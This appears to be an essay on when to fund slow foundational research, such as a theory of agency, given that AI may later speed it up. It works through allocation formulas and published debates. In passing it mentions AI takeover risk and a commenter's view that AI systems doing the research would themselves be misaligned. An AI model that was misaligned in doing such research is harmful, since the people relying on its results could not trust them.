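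Soares expects such long chains because, in his reading of the history of mathematics and science, a field often grows up around concepts that are slightly wrong. New researchers learn the subject with those concepts, until some have enough technical skill to see the problem and are still young enough to look for a different approach. Twenty-five years would be a short time for a field to go through this several times.

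One objection is that his examples come from theory, which is unusually serial. Engineers can divide their work much more easily, as the speed of wartime technology shows. This limits how widely the model applies, but it does little to reassure the theorist's funder. The objection matters more for research on digital minds, where people could run many surveys and tests of AI systems in parallel.

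A more serious difficulty is knowing which work has to be done in sequence. Researchers may have to try several chains of ideas at once to find out which one matters. Twelve teams, each with a different definition of an agent, might find a fruitful one within two years, whereas a single theorist trying the definitions in turn could take twenty. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), on how to tell when a large, well-funded push could produce human-level AI, says that several parallel approaches make a programme more robust, but that money does little to speed up sub-problems that people have to solve in sequence. So before paying for twenty years of one theorist's work, the funder should ask whether each step depends on the last or whether several teams could try the ideas at once.

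The model also leaves out any help from AI before the deadline. If AI made serial thinking five times faster in the last two years before it became dangerous, those two years would count for ten. In the case where AI arrives in year 24, that would add up to 32 years of work at human speed, and the research would finish comfortably. Soares expects a handful of years at most between the first weak general AI and the end, but that could be enough at five times the speed. The conclusion therefore depends on whether AI will shorten each step or only add workers, who would still have to wait for each step to finish.

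### More researchers and faster ones

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that economists and AI forecasters have mostly missed this question. In their usual models, each extra researcher can add less than the one before, but enough researchers could still make technology advance at any speed. He gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

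In his account, the useful amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and putting it back together. He calls this parallelisation technology, and one example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts of explosive progress hold. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, the explosion comes more slowly. If it lags further, automation may raise the rate of growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

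Trammell finds two obstacles in AI research itself. Experiments include computations that must wait for earlier ones, and researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work. The second should be easier for AI systems than for people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. But copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared biases seem especially relevant to a theory of agency, where a thousand copies of one model might all start from the same definition.

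Trammell's analysis only partly supports Soares. He thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any limit on dividing the work, which fits Ord's failure to find long serial chains in business. Those limits might start to matter once there are many AI researchers. Nobody has measured how soon that would happen, and Trammell says the question has barely been studied. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

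Rough estimates of how much extra researchers speed up progress vary widely. Models often assume that the speed of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power below one. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an exponent of 0.75, at which a hundred times as many researchers make progress about 32 times faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 forum post, in effect assumes an exponent of 0.3 when an AI company's workforce grows from 4,000 to 200,000. At that exponent, a hundredfold increase makes progress only about four times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people would probably divide up the easiest tasks first, leaving work that is harder to divide. A theory that one person has been developing alone could be even harder to divide.

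AI researchers can also work faster individually, which helps with serial work in a way that adding more researchers can't. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with 200,000 AI researchers who each match the best humans and work 50 times faster, partly because they never sleep. The post's best guess is that this company would progress about 20 times faster than an ordinary one with the same total computing power. That guess is about AI research, where experiments take up much of the time. Pure thinking might speed up more, if AI can do it well.

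The speed-up applies only to the steps that AI can take. Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a field's acceleration as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks hold things up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, uses a simpler rule from computer design called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *S* times faster, the whole job becomes

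1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

times faster. When AI does 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster, the project as a whole goes only about 1.65 times faster. To make a project five times faster, AI has to speed up more than four fifths of it, however fast it is at its own part. If the theorist spends a quarter of her time deciding whether an idea is any good, and only she can do that, her limit is a factor of four. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar result for research as a whole, which stays bounded even with unlimited computing power as long as some tasks remain for humans.

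### How long ideas have taken in the past

There is little systematic data on how long conceptual advances take. The best comes from mathematics, where both a conjecture and its proof can be dated.

*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) examined 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The simplest model that fitted was a constant 1 per cent chance of a proof each year, which means an average wait of 100 years. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal) also used conjectures from Wikipedia and found a half-life of 117 years, or an average wait of about 169 years. A new conjecture has an 18 per cent chance of being settled within twenty years on the first estimate and an 11 per cent chance on the second.

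These figures are less alarming for the theorist than they look, because they measure how long the world waited, including decades when perhaps nobody was trying, rather than how long the work takes. Conjectures also become famous partly because they are hard to settle, and Hisano and Sornette suspect that the list omits many that mathematicians settled within a few years or decades. The number of mathematicians grew throughout the period too, which hides the underlying pattern.

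The distribution of waiting times could in principle be evidence about serial depth. If a proof needed many dependent steps, it would hardly ever come early, and waiting times would cluster around some typical length. A constant yearly chance looks more like waiting for somebody to have the right idea. Hisano and Sornette had too few cases to separate the constant-chance model from several others, so the data can't resolve the disagreement between Ord and Soares.

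Individual cases vary widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives dates for four well-known conjectures in its supporting information. The Adams conjecture took 8 years, the Weil conjectures 24, the Burnside conjecture 60 and the Heawood conjecture 78. The Weil conjectures are the closest to what Soares has in mind, because mathematicians led by Alexander Grothendieck first rebuilt much of algebraic geometry, and Pierre Deligne then used the new concepts to complete the proof. Those 24 years are about as long as one of the serial parts in the model. The Yang–Mills problem suggests the opposite lesson, since some forty years passed between Balaban's techniques and the proof, and Witten blamed the delay on a shortage of mathematicians like Balaban.

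So there is some historical support for the idea that a chain of steps in deep theory may take about twenty years, but no particular estimate should be treated as reliable. A funder would do better to ask the theorist to list her own steps and explain why each has to wait for the one before it, rather than use an average from mathematics.

### Counting back from the need date

The latest starting date follows from four numbers. Let *L* be the serial years the work needs at human speed, *N* the need date, *A* the date from which AI can usefully speed up the work, and *s* the factor by which it does so. Dates count in years from now. Between *A* and *N*, AI-assisted researchers make *s*(*N* − *A*) years' progress. If that is less than *L*, people must do the rest before *A*, and the latest start is

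*A* − [*L* − *s*(*N* − *A*)].

If AI-assisted researchers can do all of it, the latest start is *N* − *L*/*s*.

Suppose the work needs 12 serial years, the answer is due in year 8, and AI makes the work five times faster from year 6. The last two years yield ten years' progress. People must do the other two years of work before then, so the latest start is year 4. Without the speed-up, the work should have begun four years ago. Small changes to these assumptions can shift the start date by years.

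| Assumption | Progress with AI | Human years needed first | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 years | 2 | Year 4 |
| AI makes the work three times faster, not five | 6 years | 6 | Now |
| The speed-up begins in year 7 | 5 years | 7 | Now |
| The answer is due in year 7 | 5 years | 7 | A year ago |
| No speed-up | None | 12 | Four years ago |

The need date matters most in this example. Moving it one year earlier removes a year of AI-assisted work, which was worth five years of human work. A funder who forgets a year of lead time will therefore think the project can wait four years when it is already late. The handover also takes time away from AI-assisted work, so if AI systems took six months to absorb what people had done, the latest start would move from year 4 to year 1.5.

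Starting at once is weak protection against AI arriving late. In the example, a team that begins in year 4 finishes on time if the speed-up comes by year 6, and a team that begins today finishes on time if it comes by year 7, so four extra years of human work make up for only one year's delay in AI. An early start protects better against AI being less useful than people hoped, which is probably the more likely problem for research that AI does poorly. The team that begins today needs only a threefold speed-up, while the later team needs a fivefold one.

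The theorist's project needs two years of unavoidable waiting and eighteen of thought. Suppose the need date is year 8 and the speed-up comes in year 5, the central guess for the end of the early period. She should do the waiting first if the order of the work allows it, because AI can't shorten it and the years after the speed-up are better spent thinking. If she starts now, she will have done three years of thinking by year 5, and AI must help her do the other fifteen in three years, a fivefold speed-up. If she starts in year 3, all eighteen must fit into those three years, a sixfold speed-up. Starting now therefore determines whether she finishes on time only if the actual speed-up is between fivefold and sixfold. If it is less than fivefold, she will be late either way, and the funder will get only whatever an unfinished theory is worth in year 8.

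## Calculating how much of the work to do now

Even if the funder knows the latest starting date, it still has to decide how much of its effort to give the theory of agency. The just-in-time argument seems to imply that it should give almost none. In a comment on *Which questions can't we punt?*, Ord agreed that this would follow if people could be certain which topics will get over a hundred times as much work before anyone needs the answer. He thought they usually can't be, and that this uncertainty substantially weakens the conclusion.

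### A discount, but rarely a veto

Take a topic with *q* = 50 per cent, an even chance of being superseded. In half of the possible futures, over a hundred times as much AI work arrives before people need the answer, and a year of work today turns out to be worth less than a hundredth of what it seemed. In the other half no appreciable AI work arrives, and the year is worth the full amount. Its expected value, as a share of the original estimate, is

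0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (less than 0.01),

which is just over half. In general, today's work keeps about 1 − *q* of its value: half at 50 per cent, a quarter at 75 per cent and a tenth at 90 per cent.

A project can still be the best choice after its value is halved. Ord points out that a particular person can be far more useful on one topic than on another, so it isn't that rare for the best project of one kind to be more than twice as good as the best of another. To justify choosing it, work on a puntable topic has to look at least 1/(1 − *q*) times as valuable as the alternative before the discount, which means twice as valuable when *q* is 50 per cent and ten times when it is 90 per cent. Timing is therefore one factor in the choice, along with importance and personal fit.

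This helps the theorist, because the funder is mostly giving up her time rather than its money. If the two topics matter equally and she would be three times as productive on agency as on a short policy project, she should switch only if *q* exceeds two thirds.

### Dividing researchers among several topics

A funder with many posts also needs to know how quickly the returns on a topic diminish. Ord assumes logarithmic returns, so doubling the work on a topic always adds the same benefit, whether from one year to two or from ten to twenty.

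The assumption of logarithmic returns suits problems whose difficulty nobody knows. If a theory of agency is as likely to take 10 researcher-years as 100 or 1,000, each tenfold increase in effort adds about the same chance of success. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* formalises this argument, starting from a probability distribution that favours no particular scale. Cotton-Barratt, one of Vaintrob's co-authors, sees the same pattern in whole fields. American drug approvals, for example, have accumulated at a roughly steady rate while spending on research grew exponentially, as they would if returns were logarithmic.

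Now let *w* be a topic's importance multiplied by its tractability, and *x* the total human work that people will have put into it by the need date. If far more AI work would make the human work worthless, the topic's expected value is *w*(1 − *q*) ln *x* (plus a constant), and one more unit of work adds

*w*(1 − *q*)/*x*.

The best division makes this figure equal for every topic, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving a researcher from a topic with a low figure to one with a high figure. So *x* should be proportional to *w*(1 − *q*). Three equally important and tractable topics with *q* of 0, 50 and 90 per cent have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so out of 16 researcher-years they should get 10, 5 and 1 respectively.

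Six of the sixteen years go to topics that AI may well take over. Ord thinks this is more than the minimal first attempts Vaintrob and colleagues recommend as a hedge.

The shares apply to all the work on a topic, including what other people have already done. If the three topics have had 4, 2 and 2 years of work, and the funder has 8 more years to allocate, the third topic has already had twice its share. It should get nothing for now, and the other two should get about 5.3 and 2.7 years.

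These figures depend heavily on the assumption about returns. Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic rule to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of that total in new ones. With square-root returns, effort should be proportional to the square of *w*(1 − *q*), and the same three topics would get 12.7 years, 3.2 years and about seven weeks. When the topics competing for posts are all young, as many in AI strategy are, a high *q* may reduce a topic's share of effort much more than Ord's rule suggests.

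### When only some AI help arrives

Ord also says that his choice between no appreciable help and an overwhelming amount might be affecting the result, and that he isn't sure how best to relax it. One way is to let *A* be the amount of AI work that arrives, in the same units as *x*, and *q* the chance that it arrives in time. One more unit of human work is then worth

*w*[(1 − *q*)/*x* + *q*/(*x* + *A*)].

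This calculation gives human work no extra credit for coming first. If the theorist solves the easy problems, AI systems will start on harder ones, so her contribution is what her year adds to the total. The table shows the share of her year's original value that remains.

| AI work that arrives | *q* = 50% | *q* = 75% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the human work | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.550 |
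| 3 times as much | 0.625 | 0.438 | 0.325 |
| 10 times as much | 0.545 | 0.318 | 0.182 |
| 100 times as much | 0.505 | 0.257 | 0.109 |

So a funder who is 90 per cent sure that AI will help should still ask how much work it will do. If AI does only as much as the humans, the theorist's year is worth five times what it would be if AI did a hundred times as much.

The amount of AI work also changes how the years should be divided among topics. If the second and third topics each get only ten researcher-years' worth of AI work, the best split of the 16 years is about 8.3, 5.6 and 2.1. The topic with a *q* of 90 per cent then gets twice as many years as before.

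*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives the general rule that the value of extra work depends on the average of 1/(total work) over the possible futures. The rule is easy to misapply, because this average can be very different from 1/(average total work). If there is an even chance that AI will add either a hundred times the human work or nothing, the theorist's year is worth just over half the original estimate. Someone who reasons that "on average, AI will do fifty times what we can" would instead divide the original estimate by the average total, which is 51 times the human work, and so value the year at about a twenty-sixth of what it is worth.

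*A* should count only useful work. Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this with an exponent, and MacAskill and Moorhouse set the same kind of exponent at 0.75. With a hundredfold AI workforce and a *q* of 90 per cent, the theorist's year keeps 13 per cent of its value at an exponent of 0.75 and 28 per cent at 0.3. *A* would be smaller still if the AI systems did the work badly.

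*A* also depends on how long AI systems have before the need date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a conservative scenario, in which AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, and an aggressive one, in which it grows 25-fold. If a question keeps its share of that effort, then in the first year after parity AI systems would do about 2.5 years' worth of the whole human field's work in the conservative scenario and 7.5 years' worth in the aggressive one. By the end of the second year, the totals would be 15 and 194 years' worth. A need date one year after parity therefore leaves a good deal for people to do, but a need date two years after parity may leave very little.

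The calculations above add human and AI work together, as if either could replace the other. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes an alternative in which people direct and judge the work of AI systems, and get more out of them the better they understand the subject. According to the post, human research today would then be worth ten times as much later.

Under logarithmic returns the effect is smaller, but it still removes the discount. If AI multiplies human understanding by a factor *m*, the topic's value is *w* ln(*mx*) = *w* ln *m* + *w* ln *x*, so an extra unit of human work is worth *w*/*x* whatever *m* is. One commenter objected that people's ability to supervise won't limit research for long. He expected better general methods for overseeing AI to help more, and to help with every topic at once. Human understanding will probably matter for longer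 in research on agency than in mathematics, because no proof checker can verify that a definition of agency is right. The true discount is probably somewhat smaller than the additive formula implies, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Worlds where the help doesn't come

In reply to Ord's comment, Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but doubted that people should think of it as a discount. If the theorist's work matters mainly in worlds where AI doesn't help in time, the funder should picture those worlds and ask how much leverage she would have in them. Those worlds looked significantly worse to him than the others, but he was unsure whether people could do more good in them.

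Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario comes about, which people should weigh together with the scenario's probability. Suppose the theorist has *k* times as much leverage in the worlds without AI help as the original estimate assumed. Her work is then worth *k*(1 − *q*) times that estimate, ignoring the small value it keeps in the other worlds. If *q* is 50 per cent, doubled leverage restores the work's full original value, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. If *q* is 90 per cent, doubled leverage leaves it at a fifth of that value, and restoring it fully would take tenfold leverage.

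Whether *k* is high depends on why the help doesn't come. If AI gets very good at engineering but stays poor at philosophy, companies could create digital minds in large numbers while legislators have only human theories to rely on. A good theory might then have unusual influence, which would make *k* high. But if a single company controls the most advanced AI and has no interest in the question, it would probably ignore the theorist too, and *k* would be well below one.

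Leverage also depends on how much is at stake. Forethought estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more when full automation of AI research comes by 2035 than when it comes by 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario could therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Similarly, the theorist might have more influence in a world without AI help, but over a future that is worth less. Fewer researchers would be working on the question in such a world, but the formula already accounts for that by dividing by *x*, so the funder shouldn't raise *k* for that reason alone.

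Some of the things that would stop AI from helping with slow research in time would also stop people. If *q* is 60 per cent, AI fails to take over the question in the other 40 per cent of cases. In some of those cases, AI fails because people need the answer sooner than anyone expected, and a twenty-year project won't be ready by then either. If that accounts for 15 of the 40 percentage points, her work keeps only about a quarter of its value.

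Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper shows that a less likely scenario can deserve more work. It compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The median guesses of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that present-day work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that it would get a tenth as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable.

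The guesses varied widely. For the amount of work alone, they ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much in the late scenario. Cotton-Barratt warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work later, the late scenario came out ahead by about a half.

Ord accepted that conditioning on the worlds without AI help is technically correct, but he wasn't sure how much it changes the simpler analysis. He found this conditioning fairly easy within a project, where a researcher can write as if no AI advice will be available, and harder when choosing between projects. He also agreed with Cotton-Barratt that people may be able to change whether the help arrives, so *q* may depend partly on what they do.

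### Whether *q* can exceed 90 per cent

Ord thinks it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that a very large amount of AI analysis will be done on an important question in time. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the tools. They might need the analysis earlier than expected, for example because ideas take time to spread. And AI's engineering abilities might take off well before its conceptual and philosophical ones. He allows that confidence above 90 per cent is possible for some questions, but not that many.

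Cotton-Barratt is more confident. He argues that something like a technological singularity would bring enormous progress on many fronts, and that some of the things people will eventually want to do are far harder than others. If something sensible becomes very easy long before people attempt a harder thing, he puts the chance that they will have done it by then above 90 per cent, though he doesn't assume they will do it as soon as it becomes possible. He suggests that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that there would be much more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

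Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree partly because they start from different assumptions about the future. Cotton-Barratt assumes by default that AI will help in time, because AI tools for strategy are an obvious thing to build and he expects plenty of demand for them. Ord gives more weight to futures that look quite different from this.

Cotton-Barratt's example works because nobody could reach the moon without first acquiring much of the science and wealth that would also support better thinking about space. Settling another galaxy is similar, so a *q* above 90 per cent seems reasonable for many questions about how to do it. By contrast, a legislature could pass a law next year on whether AI systems may own property, with or without good advice. The theory of agency falls between these two cases. The machines it is meant for won't exist until AI has improved a great deal, but that improvement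 might come mostly in engineering, which is the unevenness Ord worries about.

Commenters on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disagree about how much access outside researchers will have to AI. One says they can use the latest models on their own questions as long as at least one leading company keeps releasing models as it does today, whatever the company's managers care about. But companies also control the computing power, and another view in the discussion is that they would redirect much of it once AI could automate research. Outsiders might then have a model as good as anyone's but too little computing power to do a hundred times the human work with it.

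A disagreement about *q* matters more when *q* is high than when it is in the middle of the range. Raising *q* from 40 to 50 per cent lowers the value of today's work by about a sixth. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent, with a hundredfold AI effort, lowers that value from 0.109 to 0.020 of the original estimate, more than a fivefold drop. When *q* is high, it is therefore better to estimate the chance that AI help fails instead of *q*. Most people would call themselves "very confident" at both 90 and 99 per cent, but they can see that one failure in ten is much more than one in a hundred.

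### Estimating *q* for the theory of agency

The funder can break *q* into four conditions, and estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. AI becomes good at this kind of work early enough to do far more of it than people have done.
2. People who care about the question can use those systems.
3. Somebody directs a great deal of their work at the question.
4. Those who need the answer can recognise a good one and trust it in time.

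For *q* to exceed 90 per cent, the four have to average more than about 97 per cent.

General forecasts of AI progress are a poor guide to the first condition. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30 per cent, roughly double the earlier estimate. But the especially strong near-term gains it predicts are in software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Ord likewise notes that developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, only where they can verify success and where the industry cares enough to do a lot of training. Progress on benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be about abilities that nobody is measuring.

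Spending more on computing power may not close the gap quickly. In Forethought's *ForeWord* (November 2026), James Tillman describes models that keep improving on a task when given far more computing power than they used on any comparable task in training. He expects this to go furthest where small advances are easy to recognise, as in mathematics and hacking. It may spread to other subjects as AI gets better at noticing subtle differences in quality, so the gap could close fairly suddenly. A funder should treat the first condition as less certain for a theory of agency than for mathematics, but should not assume it is unlikely.

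The table shows a worked example in which the research is needed in eight years. It separates a theorem about agents, which a computer can check, from the definition of an agent that the theorem uses. The probabilities are only illustrative.

| | Theorem | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good enough in time | 95% | 70% |
| People who care can use it | 90% | 90% |
| Somebody directs enough work at it | 85% | 85% |
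| People recognise and trust the answer | 98% | 75% |
| *q* | 71% | 40% |
| Share of value that work today keeps | 0.29 | 0.60 |

On these figures, work on the definition keeps about twice as much of its value as work on the theorem. The result for the definition changes little if one input is wrong. Raising the first probability to 95 per cent lowers the share of value kept from 0.60 to 0.45, and lowering the last probability to 50 per cent raises it to 0.73.

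The funder can get too low a *q* from such a list in two ways. One is to treat the conditions as independent when they tend to hold together. For example, AI that is superb at philosophy would probably also be good at explaining why people should trust its answer. The other is to overlook alternative routes, as a company could do the work itself even if outsiders had no access. If the funder gives the fourth condition a low figure, they should also reduce *k*, because the same readers would have to judge the theorist's work.

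Even a bad estimate of *q* does limited harm. Suppose a funder divides its researchers between the theory of agency and an equally valuable topic that can't wait, with logarithmic returns to both. If it estimates *q* at 50 per cent when the true value is 90, it assigns a third of the researchers to agency instead of an eleventh, which is about as harmful as losing 15 per cent of its budget. The opposite error is about as harmful as losing 20 per cent.

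*How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* reports a similar result from simulations with square-root returns. With two possible futures, an even split of effort achieved 0.71 of what was possible with perfect foresight, and leaning towards the likelier future raised this to at most 0.8 on average. When the probabilities were pure guesswork, an even split did best. Improving the probabilities was a surprisingly inefficient use of effort unless the information was very easy to get. It is therefore probably worth spending an afternoon on the four conditions, but probably not worth commissioning a study of *q*.

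Suppose the theory of agency competes for the ten posts with nine topics of equal value that can't wait. At a *q* of 40 per cent, it deserves about 0.6 of a post if it is as important and tractable as each of the others, and a full post if it is about 1.7 times as valuable. If her work would come too late in a quarter of the remaining cases, it has to be 2.2 times as valuable to deserve a full post. At a *q* of 71 per cent, the figure for the theorem, it has to be about 3.5 times as valuable even before allowing for lateness, so she might justify a full post by working on the definition but not by working on the theorems.

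## Choosing which part of the work to do early

The theorist has applied for twenty years of support, but the funder could offer her two and agree with her on what to do in that time. Some parts of a research programme are worth little until someone completes the rest, but others help whoever takes over and may be worth paying for even if nobody expects her to finish.

### Unfinished work as direction for later AI

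In April 2025 Vladimir Nesov argued, in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can be worth having. Once AI systems can do research, they or the people running them will have to choose what to work on, and research done now changes which directions are described well enough to hand over. If people had a half-developed theory of agency, for example, they could tell the systems to develop it further and rely less on the systems' own judgement of what matters.

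The argument works even if advanced AI is very close. Nesov thinks it can justify research that people alone could not make practical for decades. He wants people to get as far as they can in the years or months that remain, because they can direct a line of research only as well as they understand it. He is thinking mainly of decision theory and the foundations of agency. Methods for inspecting or controlling today's models are more likely to have short-term uses, so they need this argument less.

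If he is right, Ord's discount needs another term. Ord treats a year of work as nearly worthless if AI takes over the question. Let *g* be the share of the year's value that survives in that case because the AI systems build on it. The year then keeps

(1 − *q*) + *qg*

of its original value. With *g* at 0.3, a year on a question with a *q* of 90 per cent keeps 0.37 of its value instead of 0.1. At a *q* of 40 per cent it keeps 0.72 instead of 0.6.

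If people have no chance of finishing without AI, and an unfinished answer is useless on its own, the first term is zero, leaving only *qg*. A higher chance that AI takes over then makes the year worth more. The theorist is close to this position. At a *q* of 40 per cent and a *g* of 0.3, her year would keep only 0.12 of its value. That figure depends a good deal on *g*, which nobody has measured.

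The closest thing to a test comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős posed over a thousand problems, scattered across many sources, and mathematicians wasted effort on some that others had already solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, put them on a website that gives each problem a page, a status and a discussion thread. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), credit the site with making the problems much easier to identify and solve. AI users noticed the site too. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 selected open problems that researchers resolved with substantial use of AI, and 14 are Erdős problems.

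So a well-kept list probably attracts AI work, although these problems are also unusually easy to state and check. That work doesn't necessarily go where it is most useful. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website popularised them. A few were famous, including the unit distance conjecture. But someone who lists a hundred questions about agency should expect AI systems to answer the easy ones first, whether or not anyone needs the answers.

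### Whether anyone will take it up

Nikola Jurkovic, commenting on Nesov's post, pointed out that groundwork is useful only if someone has AI systems pursue it. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their systems are unlikely to work on it, and the groundwork will probably be wasted. Jurkovic therefore wanted researchers to spend much of their effort building credibility, including a widely accepted account of how the research would do good. Good relations with the companies would also help, since there may be a period when AI agents can carry out research but still need human experts to manage them.

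John Wentworth thought this overstated how much company leaders matter, since outsiders can use public models. He thought researchers would do better to learn how to use AI researchers productively.

Two other commenters doubted that access would stay so easy. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, though Wentworth was sceptical that safety research would need much. Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop selling their best models once these became too useful for cyberattacks, or sell them only to large, vetted customers. Being 90 days behind may not hurt outsiders much today, but if progress accelerates, the same delay could leave them with far weaker models than the companies have.

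Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI had not released the model that produced the Yang–Mills proof. But Adamczewski and Bloom, neither of whom works for an AI company, were able to test a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 68 conjectures from Bloom's website. It settled two with a budget of $300 per conjecture, and a total of five after further attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000. Few theorists could afford that, but a large funder could. A theorist whose funder will pay for the AI work has less need to impress the companies.

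### Whether it could mislead

Charbel-Raphaël, who also replied to Nesov, guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. The formula gives the same tenfold reduction if *q* is 90 per cent and *g* is zero, or if *q* is 40 per cent, *g* is 0.25 and people can't finish without AI.

He also worried that flawed groundwork could entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that build on it, which would make *g* negative. If *g* is −0.1 and *q* is 90 per cent, a year's work keeps only 0.01 of its value, because the expected harm nearly cancels the expected benefit.

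AI agents doing research tend to follow what they read. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on flattery, nearly all the methods the agents tried followed one paper from 2023. Yet reading the literature also seems to have helped them. The agents achieved 29.4 per cent of the possible improvement in a run with an initial literature survey and 20.7 per cent in a run without one, though a single run of each kind proves little. On two other behaviours, agents that had started with one training method switched to another once it scored better. Agents working on a theory of agency would have no such score to compare approaches by, so there is a more serious risk that they would stick with the first one they read about.

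The form of the guidance may also matter. In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Nine agents that each started from a different, loosely stated direction improved faster and finished with better results than nine that chose for themselves, most of which soon converged on a few methods. A large pool of detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance made the results much worse, and the agents wasted effort on some that sounded principled but didn't work. The finding about detailed ideas comes from development runs, not a full experiment, and Chen and colleagues saw no benefit from giving five agents different human ideas. Still, a theorist who can't be sure of her framework would be wise to leave several rough directions instead of one detailed plan.

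Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since Nesov's argument lets theorists continue the work they already like. The suspicion is fair because the argument could defend almost any unfinished programme. The funder can ask the theorist what an AI system would do differently if it had her notes. If she can't say, *g* is probably close to zero.

Some commenters thought the whole plan relied on AI that people have no reason to trust. One called it "cope", arguing that the AI systems doing the research would themselves be misaligned. Nesov's argument partly answers this, since people who distrust an AI's judgement have more reason to choose its research directions themselves. But choosing the direction doesn't make the results reliable, and no proof checker can vet a definition of agency. Distrust is therefore also a reason to spend more of the early years on ways of telling good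 answers from bad ones.

### The dispute over new concepts

In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Vaintrob and her co-authors give two reasons to prioritise better foundational concepts. They expect these concepts to help with questions people already face, such as how AI will affect political checks and balances. They also suspect that AI will be able to work within concepts it is given before it can devise good new ones.

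Several papers make the suspicion plausible. According to *The next Fourier transform* (2026), exceptional problem solving can rely entirely on existing mathematical objects and representations. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) observes that much of AI's contribution consists of specific instances, such as a single counterexample. It contrasts these with group theory, which introduced a new kind of object that let mathematicians redescribe a whole question about solving equations. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that AI's successes don't show that it can invent new concepts and theories.

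Current evidence doesn't show whether AI can produce useful definitions and frameworks. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests AI on unpublished problems, offers no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure this ability. If nobody knows how to test for it, people may not notice when AI acquires it. New mathematics from AI, such as its work on the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't settle the question either, because new mathematics need not involve new concepts.

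A concept's value depends on how long AI can do research before it can devise good concepts itself. Suppose AI can do research within given concepts from year 3, at a hundred times the field's present capacity, and can devise good concepts from year 5. A concept that people finish by year 3 can then guide two years of AI work, equal to two centuries of the field's present effort. One finished in year 4 can guide half as much, and one finished in year 6 is too late. A concept must therefore arrive within a few years to guide much of this work, but the theorist expects to need twenty.

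The slowness also bothered a grantmaker, who doubted in a comment on *Which questions can't we punt?* that foundational work was worth it, but admitted that this might be a kneejerk reaction to the word "ontology".

The two positions are easier to reconcile for concepts that people can use now. Vaintrob and colleagues ask, as one of their foundational questions, which AI systems we should regard as entities and which as tools. If the theorist's distinction helps a regulator sort existing systems within a few months, the theorist has some evidence that it is a good one, and others have a reason to learn it. The commenter's scepticism is most warranted for concepts that will be useful only in the distant future, because they can't be tested this way.

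### What to do first

A sensible default is to start with a quick, rough answer, then begin collecting data that can only be gathered over time, write criteria for a good answer, state the problem precisely, try the hardest step, and develop new concepts last. This order reflects a judgement about how much a successor would lose, per month of the theorist's time, if nobody did that step early. The evidence for it is uneven, and some projects will need a different order.

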